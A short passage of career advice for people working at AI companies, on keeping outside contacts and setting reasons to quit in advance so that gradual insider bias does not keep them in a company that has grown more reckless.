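To limit drift, 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends whose income doesn't depend on the company, staying in touch with people who work on safety elsewhere, and being ready to quit. Expert 1 would most like alignment researchers to spend some time inside AI companies and some time outside. This would also help organisations, since people who have worked in both places can explain each group's reasons to the other.

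Being ready to quit helps only if people can still recognise when they should. Suppose someone joins a company with a worry score of 5 and plans to leave if the score rises above 6. The company then becomes more reckless, which would raise the score to 7, but working there has made the person one point less worried. Their score is only 6, so they stay, although they would have left had they judged the same events from outside. A list of reasons to leave, written before the first day and shared with a friend outside the company, would make this mistake easier to notice.
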